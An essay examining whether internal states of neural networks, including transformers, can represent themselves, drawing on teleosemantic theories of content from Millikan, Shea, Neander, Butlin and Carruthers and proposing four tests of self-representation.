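# Downstream consumer use as a test of self-representation in neural networks

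## What it means for a state to have a consumer

Downstream consumer use is a proposed test for whether a state inside a neural network represents itself. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (weights) to improve the output. The test comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which what a state represents depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. A state's consumer is a mechanism that responds to the state and whose success depends on what the state corresponds to. The test is whether some later part of the network picks up information about the state itself and does its job because that information is right.

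A network that sorts photographs by animal might have a pattern of activity in its middle layers that appears when the photograph shows a cat. The pattern's strength might be 9 for a clear photograph and 2 for a blurred one. Most people would agree that the pattern represents a cat, but does it also represent its own strength?

The pattern of numbers is the vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries a content. The content is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. In this example, the state is correct if there is a cat in the photograph. The pattern's strength is a property of the vehicle and doesn't automatically become part of the content, just as printing a word in heavy type doesn't make the word about heavy type. Anyone who measures the pattern can still learn its strength, and this information that a state carries about its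 own properties is called self-information. Self-representation is more demanding because the state's content must include the state itself or one of its properties.

### Why information is not enough

The mutual information between a variable S and itself equals its entropy, I(S;S) = H(S), which is the maximum possible. Any state that varies would therefore pass a test of self-representation that required only that the state carry information about itself.

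Some researchers would already call such a state a representation of itself. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scientific uses of "representation" into three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so heart rate represents excitement. At the second, the information must also bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later processes could use. At the third, the system must actually use the information. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which serve different research projects, but they point out that the first does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses may reach to the left for a cup on the right, yet their visual state carries as much information about the cup as before. The problem is worse when a state is said to represent its own strength, because that strength cannot differ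 from itself. Philosophers often regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

A better statistical criterion does not obviously help. In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga examine Marius Usher's theory that a state R represents S if S makes R more probable than any rival candidate does, and R makes S more probable than any rival state does. Their example is a person watching a moving red object. The brain forms one state for the colour and another for the motion, then a third that binds the two. The binding state depends on the earlier states at least as closely as it depends on the object, so the theory implies that it represents a brain state when it should represent the object. (The argument works best with the colour and motion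 states taken together, since a moving green object also triggers the motion state.) If R itself is included among the candidates, P(R | R) is 1, which no other candidate can exceed, so the theory implies that every state represents itself before anything else. A defender could exclude R by stipulation, but then the theory could not account for self-representation.

Same-order theories of consciousness need the distinction between self-information and self-representation. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when a separate state represents it; same-order theories hold that the conscious state represents itself. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, separates a version on which the state and the awareness of it are identical from versions on which one is part of the other. If self-information sufficed for self-representation, the identity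 version would count every mental state as conscious, unless some further condition excluded some of them. Kriegel also raises a reason to doubt that a state can represent itself. Naturalistic theories of content, very roughly, require a causal relation between a representation and what it represents, and no state causes itself. A theory that bases a state's content on how its consumers use it relies mainly on the state's effects, so it may avoid this problem. Peter Carruthers held a theory of this kind but has since given it up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*.

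### Millikan's account

The philosopher Ruth Millikan set out the most influential consumer-based theory in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. The theory starts from functions, and *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) roughly defines two kinds. An item has F as a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Pumping blood is a direct proper function of the heart. An item has a derived proper function if it comes from a device that has F as its own function and normally achieves F by making such items. *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013) illustrates this second kind with a chameleon. Its colour-changing mechanism may produce a skin pattern that no chameleon has ever had, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal. Derived functions matter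 for neural networks because a new input usually produces a pattern of activity that never occurred in training.

On this view, an item's function depends on its history, so an item can have a function it is unable to perform, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. The view also has the strange implication that if a perfect double of a living person formed by chance, the double's heart would have no function. Millikan accepts this. By the same reasoning, network weights that arose by chance would have no functions, while identical weights copied from a trained model would have them.

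It is less clear whether training is the right sort of history to create functions. Training usually adjusts the weights of a single network in small steps to reduce its errors, with no population of rivals competing to leave copies. But Millikan and other teleosemanticists allow learning to create functions, and Justin Garson has proposed counting the differential retention of parts as selection even when nothing reproduces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. It seems fair to treat training as a kind of learning, though it fits Millikan's talk of copies only loosely.

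A representation stands between a producer, which generates it, and one or more consumers, which respond to it. Selection or learning must have shaped the producer and consumers to cooperate. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, that beaver is the producer and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. The slap represents danger because diving has helped beavers survive when slaps coincided with danger.

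Two further ideas, Normal conditions and mapping rules, make this precise. Normal conditions are those that help explain how consumers did their job on the occasions that kept such consumers in existence. The capital N marks this historical sense, as opposed to a statistical one. A mapping rule systematically pairs possible signals with possible states of the world. When the time or place of a beaver's slap changes, so does the time or place of the danger it stands for. Honeybee dances have a richer rule, which pairs the length and direction of the dancer's run with the distance and direction of nectar. A fleeing beaver also needs oxygen, so oxygen is a Normal condition of its escape. Ryder and colleagues explain that the slap does not represent oxygen, because slaps do not vary with oxygen according to any such rule.

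The stock example is a frog catching prey. When a small dark thing moves across the frog's field of view, the visual system (the producer) generates a signal, and the prey-catching system (the consumer) shoots out the tongue. The prey-catching system's function is presumably to feed the frog, since that effect helped ancestral frogs leave descendants. The signal's content depends on what had to correspond to it for the tongue to bring those ancestors a meal. There had to be food at that place and time. A small dark moving thing was not enough, and the food did not have to be a fly. A signal for location l at time t therefore has the content "frog food here", where "here" means at l and t.

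This account makes error easy to describe. If someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog, the signal occurs and the frog's tongue shoots out and catches the pellet. The signal is false because its content comes from the correspondence that explained past feeding, which the pellet doesn't change. On a crude causal theory, by contrast, a state represents whatever causes it. If a small fox at dusk causes Joan to believe that a cat is there, her belief is about cats or small foxes, and so it counts as true.

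A signal can keep its meaning even if it is usually wrong. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, asks the reader to imagine vervet monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The calls still mean "eagle", because looking up saves lives only when there is an eagle. In Papineau's general scheme, a consumer responds to R with behaviour B and has the purpose of achieving E, and R represents the condition C under which B will bring about E. Producer and consumer can be parts of the same animal, and the consumer's purpose can be to make another representation, as when the visual system uses representations of edges to build representations of objects. This last point helps in applying the scheme to neural networks, since most parts of a network immediately produce activity for other parts to use.

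Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with the example of the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a mechanism that responds to red. The mutants enjoy the resulting state, so they climb a hill every morning toward the red sunrise and escape predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this escape. On Millikan's theory, the state then represents the absence of predators, although it responds to red and no kimu need know that predators exist. Millikan replies that signs often stand for things their producers do not directly track, as beliefs about the future do, and that the story sounds wrong because it credits the whole creature with a content that belongs to one of its mechanisms. The reply has some force, but the example still shows how much a state's content can differ from what the mechanism producing it responds to. The same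 could be true of a mechanism that responds to a state's strength.

In the cat network, later layers use the cat pattern to choose a label, and training kept the weights that produced correct labels. The presence of a cat in the photograph explains those layers' success. They may well use the pattern's strength too, perhaps to weigh "cat" against "fox", but they do well when strength goes with good evidence of a cat. So strength maps to something in the picture, and the pattern does not represent its own strength, even if a consumer uses that strength every time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes error in networks in a similar way: if a network's internal states almost match the variables of a simple circuit, but the network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to call that a misrepresentation and to cite it in explaining the wrong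 label.

Oxygen was ruled out as something the slap represents because the slap does not vary with it. The same requirement cannot rule out self-representation, because a state's strength varies perfectly with itself and pairing every state with itself is a perfect mapping. Nicholas Shea has argued that purely mathematical correspondence is too easy to satisfy to play the role Millikan gives it, and self-representation supports his argument. The test for self-representation must therefore depend on whether the correspondence explains the consumer's success. For this reason it divides into four narrower tests, and philosophers disagree about how strict these should be.

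### What can read a state in a network

Current language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which contains thousands of numbers in a large model. The vector begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer in turn reads it and adds something to it. What layer 10 adds is still present at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

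Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position t with the keys at positions s up to t, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

a(t,s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_{u ≤ t} exp(q_t · k_u / √d)

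output at t = W_O Σ_{s ≤ t} a(t,s) v_s

Here d is the dimension of the query vector, and W_O is another learned matrix that converts the result into a vector the head can add to the stream. The match between query and key determines where the head copies from, and the value determines what it copies. A state can therefore affect a head by influencing where it attends or by providing the content it copies.

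Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into output logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to compute probabilities for the next token. Most transformers rescale the vector before each of these parts uses it, so a consumer receives a state's strength relative to everything else in the stream rather than its absolute size.

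The sums above stop at position t because of the causal mask, which designers impose so that a model learning to predict the next token has no access to the answer. The mask and the order of the layers also limit which components can consume a state. Suppose layer 10 writes something at position 5. Later layers can read it at that position and, through attention, at later positions. Layer 9 cannot read it, and neither can anything at position 4. The state can affect earlier layers only through the token the model emits, which becomes the next input and passes through the whole stack, but carries only as much information about the state as the choice of token preserves. A component that can read the state may still have weights that make no use of it, so position in the network shows only which components could be consumers.

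Recurrent networks, an older design, take their inputs one at a time and keep a hidden state h that they update at each step:

h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the new input, f is a simple nonlinear function, and the weights W, U and b stay fixed across steps. In a recurrent network, the same units can produce a state at one step and be its consumer at the next, provided that responding to the earlier state is part of what training shaped them to do. This overlap may look like a problem for a theory built on producers and consumers, and Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised a related doubt about the maps in rats' brains, which may have no reader distinct from the map. Millikan's answer, as Ryder and colleagues report it, is that producers and consumers can share components and do several jobs at once.

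## What a consumer must do for a state to be about itself

In a transformer, every layer after the tenth multiplies the residual stream by its own weights, so changing what layer 10 writes to the stream will nearly always change some number at layer 30. If a consumer were any component whose output depends on a state, almost every state would have dozens of consumers, and most of them would respond to the state's strength. Millikan also requires a consumer to have a function that it performs by relying on a match between the state and something else. Some philosophers think these requirements are still too weak.

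### When having a consumer is not enough

The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses a flintlock pistol to illustrate the problem. The trigger mechanism's function is to make a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder's function is to explode when the spark touches it. So the spark has a producer and a consumer, but it would be very odd to say that it represents the pulling of the trigger.

A defender of Millikan might dismiss the pistol example because a pistol is an artefact, so Butlin also uses a biological example from Peter Schulte. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. Butlin assumes, for the sake of argument, that only one kind of stimulus triggers the release of vasopressin and that only vasopressin makes the kidneys respond this way. Millikan's theory then implies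 that vasopressin represents high blood concentration.

This argument rests on explanatory value as well as intuition. We can explain how the kidneys keep the blood healthy by saying that high blood concentration causes the release of vasopressin, that vasopressin causes the kidneys to retain water, and that this is the function of the arrangement. Calling the hormone a signal with content adds nothing to the explanation. Marc Artiga has defended liberal theories against this objection, and Butlin allows that hormones might be simple members of a broad class of representations. The claim is that a narrower class explains more.

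Kim Sterelny, Tyler Burge and Schulte look for the missing ingredient on the producer's side. On their view, a representation must come from a process that responds to many different patterns of stimulation, each of which indicates the same thing in the world. A bird called the piping plover can see a predator from various angles and distances, and it then performs a display to distract the predator. "It saw a predator" explains the display better than a description of the light on its retina does, because many other patterns of light would have led to the same display. Vasopressin, as Butlin describes it, has only one kind of trigger. (Burge takes representation to be a basic psychological kind that resists reduction to anything simpler, whereas Schulte uses the production condition to repair a reductive theory.)

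The cat pattern in a network that classifies photographs would easily meet this condition as a representation of cats, since many different arrangements of pixels produce it. Information about the pattern's own strength would not meet it, because that strength reaches later layers only as the number itself, so there is no variety of evidence for a process to sort through.

Butlin argues that the production condition is too strict, using honeybees as a counterexample. When honeybees smell the scent of familiar flowers in the hive, they fly to those flowers. The bee's internal state responds to a single kind of stimulus, a mixture of chemicals at its antennae. But the bee combines that state with a memory of where the flowers grow, it can make the same flight for other reasons, and rewards can change how it responds. Explaining why the bee flew to a chrysanthemum requires its memory as well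 as the scent. The production condition implies that the bee doesn't represent the scent, which Burge might accept, since he denies that smell usually involves representation. For anyone who finds that implausible, simple detection doesn't prevent representation if the consumer does enough with the result. Self-representation therefore remains possible even when a network only reads a number that is already there, which is as simple as detection can be.

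Butlin suggests that a representation needs an active consumer. Some ants rush toward the source of an alarm chemical. Silk trees fold their leaves at night because chemical factors act on potassium channels in the joint at the base of each leaf, making its cells swell or shrink. The ant does something in response to a chemical, whereas the change in the leaf joint merely happens to it. Butlin tries several ways to make this difference precise.

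Two proposed conditions are not enough to make a consumer active. The first is that it can respond to the same state in different ways, depending on the circumstances. If silk trees also made a substance that blocked the leaf-closing factor, the joint would have two proper responses to that factor, one with the blocker and one without, but it would be no more active than before. The second is that it can produce the same behaviour in response to something else. A second organ might release another hormone with the same effect on the kidneys as vasopressin, but vasopressin would still work exactly as it does now.

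Butlin prefers what he calls the separate mechanisms condition. The smallest mechanism whose function involves responding to the state must not be part of the smallest mechanism that generates one of the resulting behaviours, or vice versa, though the two may share parts. An ant meets this condition because its motor system makes it run for many reasons, and something else triggers running when the alarm chemical arrives. The silk tree does not, because the potassium channels that respond to the chemical are part of the joint that moves the leaf. When the mechanisms are separate, explaining how the behaviour happens is a different task from explaining how it happens at the right time, and representation helps with the second.

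The condition is harder to apply inside a brain, as Butlin concedes. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex can represent how rewarding an outcome would be. If the behaviour it causes is taken to be the calculation of which action is best, a single subsystem may both respond to the activity and do the calculating, whereas if the behaviour is the animal's movement, the mechanisms for choosing and moving are separate. Transformers raise the same difficulty. In an attention head the two roles are roughly separate, since the match between query and key selects a position and the value and output matrices do the copying, whatever made the head attend there. An MLP has no such obvious division. Yet if the behaviour is the choice of the next token, the final matrix generates it from whatever the residual stream contains, and nearly everything upstream would seem to have an active consumer.

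Butlin offers the condition as sufficient for representation, not as necessary. It concerns only whether a state represents anything at all, so a consumer could use a network's cat pattern extensively and the pattern could still be only about cats.

### What settles the content

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a theory of content that suits this problem better. It begins with correlations that a system can exploit. When a component a of the system is in state F, this must change the probability that something else, b, is in state G, so that P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb). The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, which lets it extend to new cases. For example, people who have learned to date trees by counting rings can date a tree with forty-two rings even if they have never seen one before.

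A component's states correlate with many things, so Shea asks which of those correlations explain how the system performs its tasks. He describes a toy robot that travels along a line to a power source. One component, t, correlates with the location of the source, and another, r, with the robot's own position. A third computes δ = t − r, and the robot sets its velocity as a function of δ, so it stops when it arrives. If a lamp stands at one end of the workbench, r also correlates with the brightness of the light around the robot. Brightness could help explain the robot's success, but only together with the fact that brightness varies with position. Shea calls this a mediated role. Position explains the success without that additional fact, so r represents position.

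These tasks are outcomes that the system produces across a range of circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. A component represents a condition when its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system achieves these outcomes. Shea's definition refers to components that together carry out an algorithm, so it doesn't depend on identifying a single consumer.

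In the cat network, the pattern's strength correlates perfectly with itself, but this correlation plays only a mediated role, like the brightness on the workbench. It helps to explain the correct labels only together with the fact that high strength goes with good evidence of a cat.

For the state's own strength to matter directly to the consumer's success, the task has to concern the state. Suppose engineers sometimes double the strength of the cat pattern and train a later component to flag the doubled cases. Whether a flag is correct depends on whether the pattern was doubled, regardless of what the photograph shows, so no fact about cats could explain the component's success. The component would need some trace of the doubling, such as a strength out of proportion to the rest of the stream, and that trace could mislead it.

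Shea accepts that content is sometimes indeterminate. The robot's t might represent the location of a power source, or of something worth reaching, and nothing in such a simple system makes one reading correct rather than the other. The same could happen with a network whose task is to report its confidence, if "this state is strong" and "this answer is probably right" explained its success equally directly.

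Karen Neander denies that consumers determine the content of perceptual states. On her view, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, but it cannot respond to whether they are nutritious. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, not frog food. Neander argues that neuroscientists need this content to explain how the visual system gets from light on the retina to a signal. Consumer-based theories instead determine content by how the signal is used. Papineau, for example, takes the content of a vervet monkey's alarm call from what the listeners do.

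Neander's view also changes what counts as an error. If a healthy frog snaps at a lead pellet, its visual system has responded to the sort of thing it is supposed to respond to, so the state is true. The state would be false if a damaged visual system produced it when nothing small and dark was there.

The choice matters for self-representation because a producer can only respond to something that is already the case. Layer 10 cannot set the strength of a pattern in response to the strength it is about to set. At most, the pattern could represent an earlier state or something about the input from which layer 10 built it. Neander's view therefore still faces the worry that no state causes itself. Anyone who thinks that states can represent their own current properties needs a theory in which downstream processing helps determine content.

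### Criteria written for language models

These theories come from work on animals and brains. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns some of their shared ideas into criteria for neural networks. Harding suggests that a pattern of activations across a task's inputs represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

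Researchers can test the information criterion by training a probe to predict Z from the activations, h, and checking it on inputs it has not seen. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never smaller than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus that loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). The use criterion is the counterfactual that the system would do worse at the task if someone reduced the information about Z in the form that later layers decode and left the activation otherwise unchanged.

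It is difficult to change one property encoded in a vector without changing others, because one vector carries information about many properties. A model that reads "The man with the children" might encode both whether each noun is singular or plural and the grammatical structure of the phrase, and trying to erase the information about number could damage the information about structure. The difficulty is worse with self-information. When the strength of the cat pattern is also the network's evidence for a cat, changing the strength also changes the evidence that later layers receive. An intervention can show that later layers use the strength, but not whether they use it as information about the state or about the photograph.

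Harding's misrepresentation criterion has an even stronger consequence, because a strength of 9 cannot falsely indicate that the strength is 9. Baker and colleagues describe a kind of error in which a state contains good information but the system misuses it. Such an error doesn't meet the criterion, because the state is still accurate. A later layer could treat a strength of 9 as if it were 4, for instance, but the mistake would be the consumer's. For the state itself to be wrong, one of its properties must represent another. For example, its direction might indicate that it came from the input when an engineer had inserted it.

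Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that Harding's criteria are too strict and offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state R to represent a feature z: R carries information about z; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z; and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The behaviour need not succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map of Toronto. A map that is accurate only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would.

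Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Having a map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they make other trips. This seems a fair point about explanation, but Harding wanted to make claims about representation testable, and a test has to use some task.

The maps show that accuracy and success do not always go together, but they do not show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The highway map is wrong about the side streets, so it satisfies Harding's criterion. A printed map also gets its content from the people who drew it, and keeps that content however badly a driver uses it. A state inside a network has no mapmaker, so something else must determine its content if success plays no part.

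Yetman does not discuss self-representation, but Yetman's conditions would also make it very easy. The cat pattern, for example, carries information about its own strength, later layers can exploit that information, their behaviour depends robustly on it, and the pattern is part of the mechanism. Under these conditions, every state whose strength matters downstream would represent its own strength. That is a good reason to keep a requirement about success, at least for self-representation.

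Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets two requirements for a structural correspondence to ground representation. In such a correspondence, relations among a network's states mirror relations among things outside it, as when the activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between colours. The first requirement, causal sensitivity, is that the system responds to the relations among its states. Following Shea, Williams imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour and that their shades happen to mirror some pattern in the world. This resemblance fails the requirement because nothing in the brain responds to those shades. The second, success relevance, is that the correspondence helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. If distances between a frog's neural states matched distances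 between asteroids in another galaxy, the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies, even if its brain responded to the distances between its states.

In the harder cases, the system could plausibly be exploiting either of two things. The statistics of colour words also resemble the structure of colours, so a language model might rely on the word statistics and match the colours as a side effect. Williams proposes altering the activations to fit one candidate better than the other, then doing the reverse, and seeing which change improves performance more. This requires cases where the two candidates differ. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, although both cities are in Australia. Chen and colleagues did part of such an experiment in 2023. They pushed the activations of two language models away from values that matched the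 real coordinates of cities, and the models got worse at naming the countries those cities are in. Williams points out that the experiment did not test word statistics as the rival candidate. The same strategy could test whether a system exploits a state's own strength or the fact about the world that this strength usually indicates.

A simpler network shows how closely content can follow the training task. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that gives every word a vector. Mallory began with Word2Vec, according to Umeå University's announcement of an earlier talk with the same title. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict which words occur near one another, and the network learns the vectors in the process. Mallory argues that the vectors are pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe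 how things are and direct a response, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. Changes from one vector to another also correspond to changes in those contexts. The natural consumer is the part of the network that makes the predictions, and it reads every number in the vector. But its success depends on facts about text, so nothing in this account makes a vector represent its own numbers.

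### The four tests

Together these accounts supply most of what a test of self-representation needs. It has four parts:

1. Information test: does the state carry information about one of its own properties in a form the consumer can pick up?
2. Use test: does the consumer's response change when that information changes and everything else is held fixed?
3. Success test: is the consumer's success explained by a match with the state's own property, and not only with some fact in the world?
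4. Same-state test: does the self-directed content belong to the state itself, and not to a further state made downstream?

The information test combines an information criterion, which Harding and Yetman share, with Yetman's further requirement that the system can exploit the information. The phrase "in a form the consumer can pick up" also reflects the distinction Baker and colleagues draw between information and usable format. Without this phrase, every state that varies would pass the test. The phrase excludes, for example, some information about a vector's absolute length. Most transformers rescale the vector before each component, so a probe applied to the raw vector might recover a length that no part of the network receives.

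The use test comes from Harding's counterfactual and the causal sensitivity that Williams requires. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a system could use from information that it does use. "Everything else" must include the input and the rest of the stream, but when a property of the state is itself evidence about the world, "everything else" cannot include that evidence. The use test must therefore be combined with the success test.

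The core of the success test, that the match plays an unmediated role in explaining success, comes from Shea, and Williams's success relevance applies much the same idea to language models. Both build on Millikan's view that content depends on what explained the consumer's past successes. The word "match" reflects Harding's requirement that error be possible, since two things match in an interesting sense only if they could have failed to. The words "not only" allow a state to have two contents, one about the world and one about itself. The success test is the most contestable of the four. Yetman would presumably drop it, and Neander would look at the state's producer instead of its consumer. Butlin's requirement of an active consumer is not on the list because it bears on whether a state represents anything at all, though finding an active consumer would strengthen any positive verdict.

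Philosophers disagree about whether training or deployment supplies the function that the success test relies on. Williams appeals to training. Pre-training on text rewards a model for predicting the next token, and later training on human preferences rewards answers that people judge helpful or true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw", a model with only the first kind of training would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", while a model with the second kind would fail. Harding stipulates the task, to avoid the question of whether a language model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. She notes that researchers may want to explain how a model performs tasks it wasn't trained for. She also leaves open whether learning from examples in a prompt can create functions, and observes that selection works on whole models too, as the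 less successful ones fall out of use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, stress Shea's view that a creature formed by chance could later acquire contents by learning from feedback. Training is the more plausible source when the consumer is a single attention head, because deployment usually doesn't change the weights and so cannot explain why the head responds as it does. But that makes the success test harder to pass, because neither next-token prediction nor human ratings directly check a model's internal states. In an ordinary language model, a consumer could therefore acquire a self-directed function only as a means to something else.

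### Which state is the same state

The same-state test has no counterpart in Harding, Yetman or Williams, whose examples concern what states represent about inputs or the world. It comes from the contrast between same-order and higher-order theories of consciousness. In a transformer the contrast is hard to apply, because every layer writes to the same vector. If c_i is what layer i adds at some position, then after layer n the stream there contains

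x_n = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

Harding takes the whole vector at one layer and position as a natural vehicle of content. That suits a question about what information is available at that point, but it makes self-representation too easy to achieve. Suppose layer 10 adds 9u, where u is the direction of the cat pattern, and layer 20 adds a different direction, w, whenever the amount of u exceeds 6. The vector after layer 20 then contains both the cat pattern and a signal that the cat pattern is strong. If the whole vector is the state, it represents one of its own parts. Treating the entire stream, from first layer to last, as one state has the same result. Any representation of the network's own processing would count as self-representation just because of where it was stored.

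A better candidate is the contribution that a producer makes and a consumer reads. In the example, 9u is one state and w is another. Unless something has cancelled it, 9u is still the same state at layer 30, although the rest of the vector has changed. A component at layer 30 that reads the amount of u directly consumes the original state. A component that reads only w consumes a higher-order state. If w represents anything about the network, it represents the cat pattern, not itself.

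One way to decide is to remove w while leaving 9u in place. If the component at layer 30 still responds properly to the pattern's strength, the original state may have self-directed content. If the response disappears, that content belonged to w.

Some cases are harder to classify. If layer 15 adds another 3u, no later component can distinguish the result from a single write of 12u, so this seems to be one state with two producers. If layer 15 adds −9u, the state is gone. If it removes 9u and writes 9v, where v is a new direction, all the information survives, but the consumers of u have lost their input and other components may now have one. Counting 9v as a new state fits the idea that vehicles are things consumers can read, though someone more interested in the information than in the vehicle might call it the same state. Real networks also use directions that overlap slightly, so a component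 that reads u will pick up traces of other states.

A same-order theorist might object that u and w could form a single complex state, one part of which represents the other. In a transformer, sharing a residual stream can't be enough to make them a single state. The objection would be more plausible if some consumer needed both parts to do its job.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that the distances between activations can carry content because attention heads compute with those relations. A standard recurrent network compresses everything into one hidden state and has no operation that compares embeddings in this way. When a head at position 9 compares its query with a key at position 5, it uses a relation between the two states rather than a property of either one. When the head then copies information from position 5 to position 9, the copy is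 a new state, and anything that reads only the copy has not consumed the original, though the head has.

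## Carruthers's theory of one state with two consumers

The philosopher Peter Carruthers used to hold that a conscious experience represents itself as well as the world, and that it represents itself because of one of its consumers. His theory is the closest philosophical precedent for a consumer-based test of self-representation. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the visual system produces a percept (a perceptual state) with the content "red". Some of the percept's consumers form beliefs about the tomato or plan what to do with it. Another, the "mind-reading" system, forms thoughts about minds, including the perceiver's own, and can use the percept to judge "that looks red to me". In *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, Carruthers argues that being available to this system gives the percept the further content "seems red".

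Carruthers wanted to explain phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it. Some percepts seem to lack it. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, appear to be blind in part of their visual field, yet they can accurately guess whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers argues that such percepts lack phenomenal consciousness because they guide behaviour without reaching the mind-reading system, and so represent only the world.

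### The argument from consumer semantics

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A short-term memory store holds some of our percepts and makes them available to several consumers, including one that can form thoughts about experiences.
2. What a state represents depends partly on what its consumers are disposed to do with it or infer from it.
3. The mind-reading system can go straight from a percept of red to the judgement that one is having an experience of red.
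4. So the percept represents the experience as well as the colour.
5. A state with both contents presents itself to its subject, and that is why there is something it is like to be in it.

Step 2 is consumer semantics, and step 4 depends entirely on it. Without it, steps 1 and 3 describe only a percept of red and a disposition to have a further thought. If a state's content depended only on its causes, adding a downstream consumer would not change the percept's content, because red things would still cause the percept.

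Millikan's theory is one form of consumer semantics, but Carruthers prefers inferential role semantics. On this view, content depends on the inferences a thinker is disposed to make, whether or not evolution or learning selected for them. In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, Carruthers adds that only immediate inferences count. Otherwise the sight of a fruit might represent that it ripens in July or is Aunt Anne's favourite.

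Carruthers gives independent evidence for step 2. People who put on lenses that turn the visual field upside down see everything inverted at first. If they move around and act while wearing them, they eventually see the scene upright again, although the input to their eyes is the same as before. Carruthers's second example is that children come to understand, at around three or four, that seeing can be partial or mistaken. He thinks that the thought "A sees B" then means more to them than it did at two. He credits Andrew Woodfield with an alternative, that the thought means the same throughout and older children know more about seeing. Carruthers replies that developmental psychologists distinguish concepts in his way, but this is a fairly weak reason to think that the contents really differ.

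The lenses are better evidence, but they show only that consumers can change what a percept represents about the room. Even the children's thought is about someone's seeing, not about itself. So both examples support step 2, but they don't settle whether a consumer can make a state represent itself.

### Why not an inner sense or a separate thought?

Carruthers's main rivals put the higher-order content in a second state. On inner sense theory, which David Armstrong and William Lycan defended, a faculty scans our percepts and produces further perceptual states that represent them. Carruthers objects that such a faculty would be hard to evolve and that nobody has found a function for it that a capacity for higher-order thought wouldn't serve. It should also malfunction sometimes, but this never seems to happen. If someone saw a surface as red while their inner sense represented the experience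 as one of orange, they would sincerely say that the surface was red but looked orange to them.

Another problem for the inner-scanner view is that the scanner's own sensitivities should affect how it represents the brain events it detects, just as the eye's sensitivities affect how we see the world. But when people attend to their experience of a red rose, they find only the redness of the rose. The view that a percept has two contents explains this easily, because attending to the experience and attending to the colour involve the same state.

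In David Rosenthal's theory, a percept instead becomes conscious when it causes, without inference, a separate thought that one is having it. Carruthers asks why a belief about an unconscious percept should give that percept a feel. Rosenthal points out that learning new concepts can transform the taste of wine, which suggests that higher-order thoughts do affect experience. Carruthers answers that a novice learns concepts such as "fruity" and "smooth", which apply to the wine and not to the experience. He allows that Rosenthal could adopt the consumer-based explanation too, but then there would be no reason to require that the thoughts actually occur.

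### Can availability confer content without use?

On Carruthers's theory, a percept has its second content even if the perceiver never thinks about the experience, because the perceiver is disposed to have such thoughts. Carruthers compares this to believing a forecast that the afternoon will be cold and wet. The belief has a conjunctive content before the believer concludes that the afternoon will be wet. It has that content only because the believer is disposed to draw such conclusions.

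This comparison also helps with a worry about circularity, which is that the disposition to think "what a vivid experience!" cannot make an experience vivid if people have the thought because the experience is already vivid. But a belief that it will be cold and wet can explain someone's conclusion that it will be wet, even though the disposition to draw such conclusions is part of what gives the belief its content. Carruthers concedes that the content cannot explain why people have the disposition at all. That would be like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it is a soporific.

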